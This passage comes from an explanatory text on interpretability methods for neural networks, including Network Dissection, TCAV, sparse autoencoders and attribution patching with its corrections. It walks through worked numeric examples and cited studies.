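Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to small convolutional networks that predict how ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. The gradient of a cell's predicted response with respect to the pixels shows which visual pattern would excite the cell at that moment. This pattern changed with the combination of active modes, sometimes from a bright centre with a dark surround to a slanted or textured shape. Earlier research found that hidden units in these networks correlate with recordings from real retinal cells, so the modes suggest hypotheses for experiments on the eye.

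### Network Dissection and the names of channels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names channels automatically, using images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, many of them pixel by pixel. For each channel, it finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It then enlarges the channel's activation maps to the size of the images and marks the area above this level. For each concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and labelled areas, which is the area in both divided by the area in either. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept. A channel that matches several concepts gets the name of the best match.

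This threshold is low. Suppose a channel is active over 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 100,000 pixels, and the two areas share 10,000 pixels. The IoU is 10,000/190,000 = 0.053, so the channel counts as a lamp detector although 90% of its active area is outside the lamps. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* have an IoU of at most 0.3.

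Many of the names still make sense to people. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, raters judged 71% of the automatic names to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the channels that people could interpret, which were 194 of 256 in the last layer. A channel can go without a name simply because its concept is missing from the collection.

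Bau and colleagues compared the 256 channels with random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which a later layer could undo, so no information was lost. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Single channels are therefore much easier to name than random mixtures, though a carefully chosen mixture could match a concept better than any single channel.

Naming a channel doesn't show that the network uses it to recognise anything. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* therefore calls for switching channels off. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up to *Network Dissection*, switched channels off to find which kinds of scene they matter for.

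### Grad-CAM's explanations in words

Selvaraju and colleagues gave such names to the channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on photographs of places. They ranked the channels by their Grad-CAM weights $\alpha^c_k$ and listed the names of the five highest and five lowest. For a picture labelled "bookstore", the highest included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car".

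The lowest-ranked names are easy to misread, because the weight measures how sensitive the score is to a channel, not how much the channel contributed to it. If a bookstore picture contains no sky and the sky channel is off, that channel has taken nothing away from the score, however negative its weight. Ranking the channels by gradient × activation would better show what counted against "bookstore" in this picture.

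The explanations can also leave out something the network used. For a picture labelled "elevator door", the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted a door, but "door" was not among the names. Selvaraju and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.05 to avoid unreliable names, and the channels that detected doors scored lower. With a lower threshold, more channels would get names, but more of the names would be wrong.

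### When one unit responds to several things

A single name for a unit can be correct but still misleading. In a GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found a channel that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They call these generalisations, which is plausible for the first pair but less so for the second. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. If a channel that detects both books and waterfalls is named "book", an explanation of a waterfall picture would strangely include "book".

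Achtibat and colleagues examined a similar case, channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16, which responded to thin white strokes. The network used it to recognise watermarks, which appear on many ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles, mops and can openers, but also a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could therefore make it worse at recognising pumas. A heatmap for the channel and a chosen class can show which of these features mattered in a particular picture, but no single name fits all the channel's uses.

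### Directions for concepts: TCAV

A combination of units can have a clearer meaning than any one of them. Suppose unit 1 responds equally to dogs and horses, and unit 2 responds only to horses. A dog gives activations of (1, 0) and a horse gives (1, 1), so subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the horse. This combination is the direction (1, −1) in the space of activations.

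Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find such directions from examples. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors":

1. Collect images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. In some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough for a concept.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector.
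3. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", measure how the class score changes if the activations move slightly in this direction. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer, multiplied by $v$ unit by unit and added up.
4. The TCAV score is the fraction of the images for which the result is positive.

If the gradient at one zebra picture is (2, 1) and $v$ is (1, −1), their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so this picture counts as positive. If $v$ is (1, 0), the dot product is the ordinary gradient at unit 1.

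Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine", as expected. Any set of images produces a direction, even a meaningless one, so they typically repeated the training 500 times with different random images and tested whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. This score uses only the sign of each result, so a concept that raises every image's zebra score slightly gets a 1, the same as one that raises them all by a lot. *α-TCAV* (2026) therefore describes the TCAV score as measuring how common positive effects are.

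The direction that best separates two sets of images can differ from the change that the concept causes. In the example with dogs and horses, suppose the random images include some horses. The classifier that separates the two sets may then learn the direction (1, −1) for "dog". If the score for a class "stable" depends only on unit 2, its gradient is (0, 1). Adding a dog to a picture changes only unit 1, so it doesn't affect the "stable" score. Yet the dot product of the gradient and the learned direction is −1 for every picture, which gives a TCAV score of 0 and suggests that dogs count strongly against "stable".

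*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that commonly used linear classifiers can produce arbitrary TCAV scores for this kind of reason. In a controlled test on bird images, the classifiers gave the concept "wing" a negative effect although its true effect was positive. Directions based on how activations change with the concept gave the right sign. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's direction may depend on where the concept appears in the image, may be entangled with other concepts' directions, and may not match between layers.

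### Features from sparse autoencoders

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of directions, called features, from a layer's activations. It then rebuilds each image's activations from a few of these features. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning, because the autoencoder can have many more features than the layer has units.

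The results for vision are encouraging but depend on how one measures meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a separate image network to score whether features had a single meaning. It found more single-meaning features as the dictionary grew to as much as 16 times the width of the layer. Scores from two image networks followed very similar patterns.

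*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a ResNet-18, allowing 16 to be active at a time. Giving more weight to dimensions that already had a single meaning made the features more consistent, measured as the share of the images that most strongly activate a feature that belong to their most common class. A feature that responded perfectly to stripes would score poorly by this measure if half of those images were zebras and half were tigers. The ResNet-18 had also been trained in a way that favours single meanings, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

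A feature with a clear meaning may still have little effect on the output. Melander and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on activations and on contributions in a vision transformer, ViT-B. In the token features after each block, the activation modes correlated more strongly with the classes than the contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, switching off the main channels of a class's activation mode hurt other classes more than the class itself. Switching off the main channels of a contribution mode hurt the intended class more than others, although the effect was weaker than in ResNet-50.

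## Estimating the effect of replacing a hidden activation

Instead of switching a hidden unit off, as ablation does, activation patching gives it the activation it has on another input:

1. Run the network on a first input and record the output.
2. Run it on a second input and store the hidden activations.
3. Run the first input again, but replace one unit's activation with its value from the second run, and recompute the layers after it.
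4. Subtract the original output from the new one. The difference is the effect of the patch.

In the two-pixel example, the score is 3 × unit 1 + unit 2. For the image (1, 0.8), the units are 0.2 and 0.3 and the score is 0.9. For the image (1, 0.2), the units are 0.8 and 0 and the score is 2.4. Copying unit 1 from the second run into the first gives a score of 3 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.7, an effect of +1.8. Copying unit 2 instead gives an effect of −0.3.

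Researchers usually choose two inputs that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". In the second sentence, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Both sentences require the model to recognise English and to expect a name, so patching between them mostly isolates how the model works out which name is right.

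The third step must be repeated for every unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient computation. Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of one activation, with the rest of the input fixed. Let $a$ be the activation's value on the first input and $a'$ its replacement. The first-order Taylor expansion gives

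$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

In the two-pixel example, the estimate for unit 1 is (0.8 − 0.2) × 3 = 1.8. This is exact because the score is linear in the hidden units.

If the replacement is zero, the formula becomes $-a\,\partial M/\partial a$, or minus gradient × activation. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a neural network to prune. If the second input is a black image, the formula is the gradient × change in activation that Shrikumar and colleagues tested on handwritten digits.

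One forward pass on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass on the first input gives the gradients. Estimating the effect of replacing each unit's activation then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each perform a separate attention step. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token text, one at a time, takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

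The estimate fails when the gradient changes between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose $M(a) = a^2$, and we replace $a = 1$ with 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2. If we instead replace 0 with 1, the true effect is +1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0.

Some choices of output make every estimate zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero for every unit.

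### Uses in vision models

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most activation-patching studies concern models that process only text. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), one of the exceptions, patched a vision transformer trained to count objects, using one image with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. Copying the square's activation in the middle layers from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the predicted count from 1 to 2. The reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The square was in both images, so its token had apparently gathered information about the rest of the picture. A Grad-CAM map that highlighted this token would wrongly suggest that the evidence came from the square alone.

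*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time to its value from the clean run to see which components carried the visual information. Each of the four model families needed its own patching code because images enter their networks in different ways.

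Ablation can test groups of units found in a vision model. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) switched off such groups in the vision transformer of a CLIP model, which lowered its accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while switching off the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns importance scores mainly for language models. To check that the method also works on a vision transformer, it replaced patches with their average colour in a single photograph of a dog and a cat.

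The main tests of attribution patching's accuracy, described below, all used language models. Vision transformers have similar attention steps, so they may well share some of the same problems, but their error rates could differ.

### A poor estimate that finds the right connections

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were close for the outputs of attention heads but poor for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Replacing the whole residual stream is a much larger change, so a linear estimate is less likely to be accurate.

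Syed and colleagues patched the connections between components, such as what one attention head passes to a later one, in a small model that completes documentation for computer programs. The results of attribution patching and activation patching were only weakly correlated, with an R² of 0.27.

The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took this to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope is low because the two sets of scores disagree. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the scores' spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the spreads must be almost equal. Syed and colleagues did find real overestimates among the connections with extreme scores. When they gradually changed the activations for these connections, the output rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial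 gradient predicted too large an increase.

Yet attribution patching was good at finding circuits, the sets of connections that a model uses for a task. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to rank all the connections and checked how well the top ones matched these circuits. It did better on two of the tasks than ACDC, a slower method that patches connections one by one and removes those with little effect.

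Both results can be true because finding a circuit only requires ranking its connections above the others. Suppose four connections have true effects of 10, 2, 0 and 0, and the first two form the circuit. If the estimates are 2, 10, 0 and 0, their correlation with the true effects is only 0.06, but the two connections with the highest estimates are still the two in the circuit.

The test also compared methods against circuits that people had found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect, rather than against activation patching results. A method can match those circuits well without predicting the effects of patches. On the documentation task, using attribution patching to discard some connections and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than attribution patching alone.

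### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues worried mainly about important units that attribution patching misses. If the method wrongly gives a unit a high score, an exact patch will reveal the mistake, but nobody is likely to check a unit with a low score. They found two common causes of such misses and proposed a fix for each. They call the improved method AtP\*.

The first cause is saturation in the attention step. The network compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which determine how much information the token takes from each of the others. If only one key changes, its weight follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score relative to the others. At $s = 6$, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.0025. If a patch reduces $s$ to 0,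 the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The linear estimate of this change is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, which is more than 30 times too small.

AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers after them. In the example, it uses the correct change of −0.498. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1. To reduce this problem, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an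 estimate of 10, so the unit is less likely to be overlooked. This fix takes an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many texts, because the effects rarely cancel in all of them.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the units with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check candidates by exact patching. Attribution patching needed far fewer than alternatives such as patching random groups of units, and AtP\* improved on it. To estimate what AtP\* might have missed, they patched random groups of the remaining units. The tests measured how well the methods ranked units, not how accurately they estimated effect sizes.

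### Correcting for curvature

Integrated gradients can also be applied to a hidden activation, by averaging the gradient of $M$ as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. For $M(a) = a^2$, the average gradient between 1 and 0 is 1, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −1, gives the correct effect of −1. Averaging fixes saturation here for the same reason it does at the pixels.

However, each unit needs its own path, which takes several backward passes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that for models with 8 billion or more parameters, a ten-step path for every attention head would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. Moving all the units together takes less computation, but the gradient at each unit then also reflects the changes in the others.

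Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. If $\delta = a' - a$ is the change in an activation, then

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \delta\,M'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 M''(a)$$

For $a^2$, the second derivative is 2, so the new term is ½ × 1 × 2 = +1. Adding it to the first-order estimate of −2 gives exactly −1. An attention head's output is a list of numbers, so $M''$ becomes a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The method backpropagates a second time, through the gradient calculation, to get the product of this matrix and $\delta$ without computing the whole matrix.

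They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched unit. A correction that used only the curvature of the unit's own activation function had an error of more than 750%, worse than no correction. AtP\*'s fix for attention also accounts only for the first step after the patch, so it can't correct for curvature in later steps.

The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects. The model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary in the name task, and statements of fact in the factual task.

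| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |

A single second-order correction made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse. This can happen when the patch is so large that higher-order terms matter. For example, if $M(a) = a^5$ and we replace 1 with 0, the true effect is −1. The first-order estimate is −5, and the second-order term adds 10, for a total of +5. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.85. On the factual task, even the best of these methods left an error of about 40%.

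Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to flag unreliable estimates. For $a^2$, this ratio is 0.5. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Calculating the ratio requires the second-order term, so the ratio is mainly useful for deciding which units need more steps or an exact patch.

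The single-step correction reportedly takes two backward passes per head, and the five-step version takes ten. An exact patch of one head takes one forward pass, so exact patching seems the better choice for a short list of doubtful heads.

### Learning from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct the estimates for other units too. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the test error. The components' errors were similar from one text to the next, so measuring a few well-chosen components can remove much of the error.

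Their method, Guided-AP, has a version for a single text:

1. Estimate every unit's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample of units exactly, including some with high estimates and some with low ones.
3. Add the sample's median error to the estimates of all unmeasured units.
4. Spend the remaining exact patches on the units with the largest estimates.

If the errors in the sample are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, the median is 0.2, so an estimate of 1 for an unmeasured effect becomes 1.2. The median prevents one huge error from distorting all the other estimates.

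With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than with the same computing time spent only on checking the largest estimates. The reduction was 11% to 24% for Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% for Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. Taking the correction from the units with the largest estimates almost doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks, compared with no correction.

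A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier texts and uses it to correct the estimate of the component's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected attribution patching. But for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples they measured were not representative, because they had mostly chosen examples with large estimates. The correction must also be used on hundreds or thousands of texts before it saves as much computation as the initial measurements require.

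### What even an exact patch leaves open

An exact patch measures the effect of one particular replacement. Suppose a dog classifier relies on a channel that responds to fur. Replacing the channel's activation with its value from a cat photograph may change the score very little, because cats have fur too. Replacing it with the value from a car photograph could change the score greatly. Both results are correct, and choosing the replacement is similar to choosing a baseline for integrated gradients.

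The choice of output also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on how to choose the output or how to corrupt the input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about pitfalls in choosing the output.

Results can differ even between inputs for the same task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, patched the connections in Gemma-2-2B on addition problems. The rankings of the connections fell into about five groups, depending on how many digits the two numbers had. An average over all the problems would hide these differences.

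The direction of the patch matters when units can replace each other. Suppose two units are both 1 on one input and both 0 on another. The table shows the effect of patching a single unit in each direction:

| Output | One unit from 1 to 0 | One unit from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two units | 0 | +1 |
| Smaller of the two units | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, either unit is sufficient for a high output, so neither is necessary. In the second, both are necessary. Nanda therefore distinguishes patches that test whether an activation is sufficient from those that test whether it is necessary. He also describes heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when an earlier head is removed, so the earlier head can seem unimportant when it is patched.

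The effects of patching units one at a time do not add up to the effect of patching them together. For example, if the output is the product of two units that are both 1, setting either or both to 0 changes the output by −1, but the two separate effects add up to −2. Predicting the joint effect would also require a second-order term for each pair of units, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units.

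A patch can have a larger effect when it replaces only part of a hidden state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part of a hidden state to copy. In one small language model reading film reviews, copying a learned part of the last state before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole state. To first order, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has an effect of +3 and the whole has an effect of +1, the rest must have an effect of −2. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the learned part represents the review's sentiment more cleanly. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of copying the whole state, rather than to maximize the effect, most of the excess disappeared.
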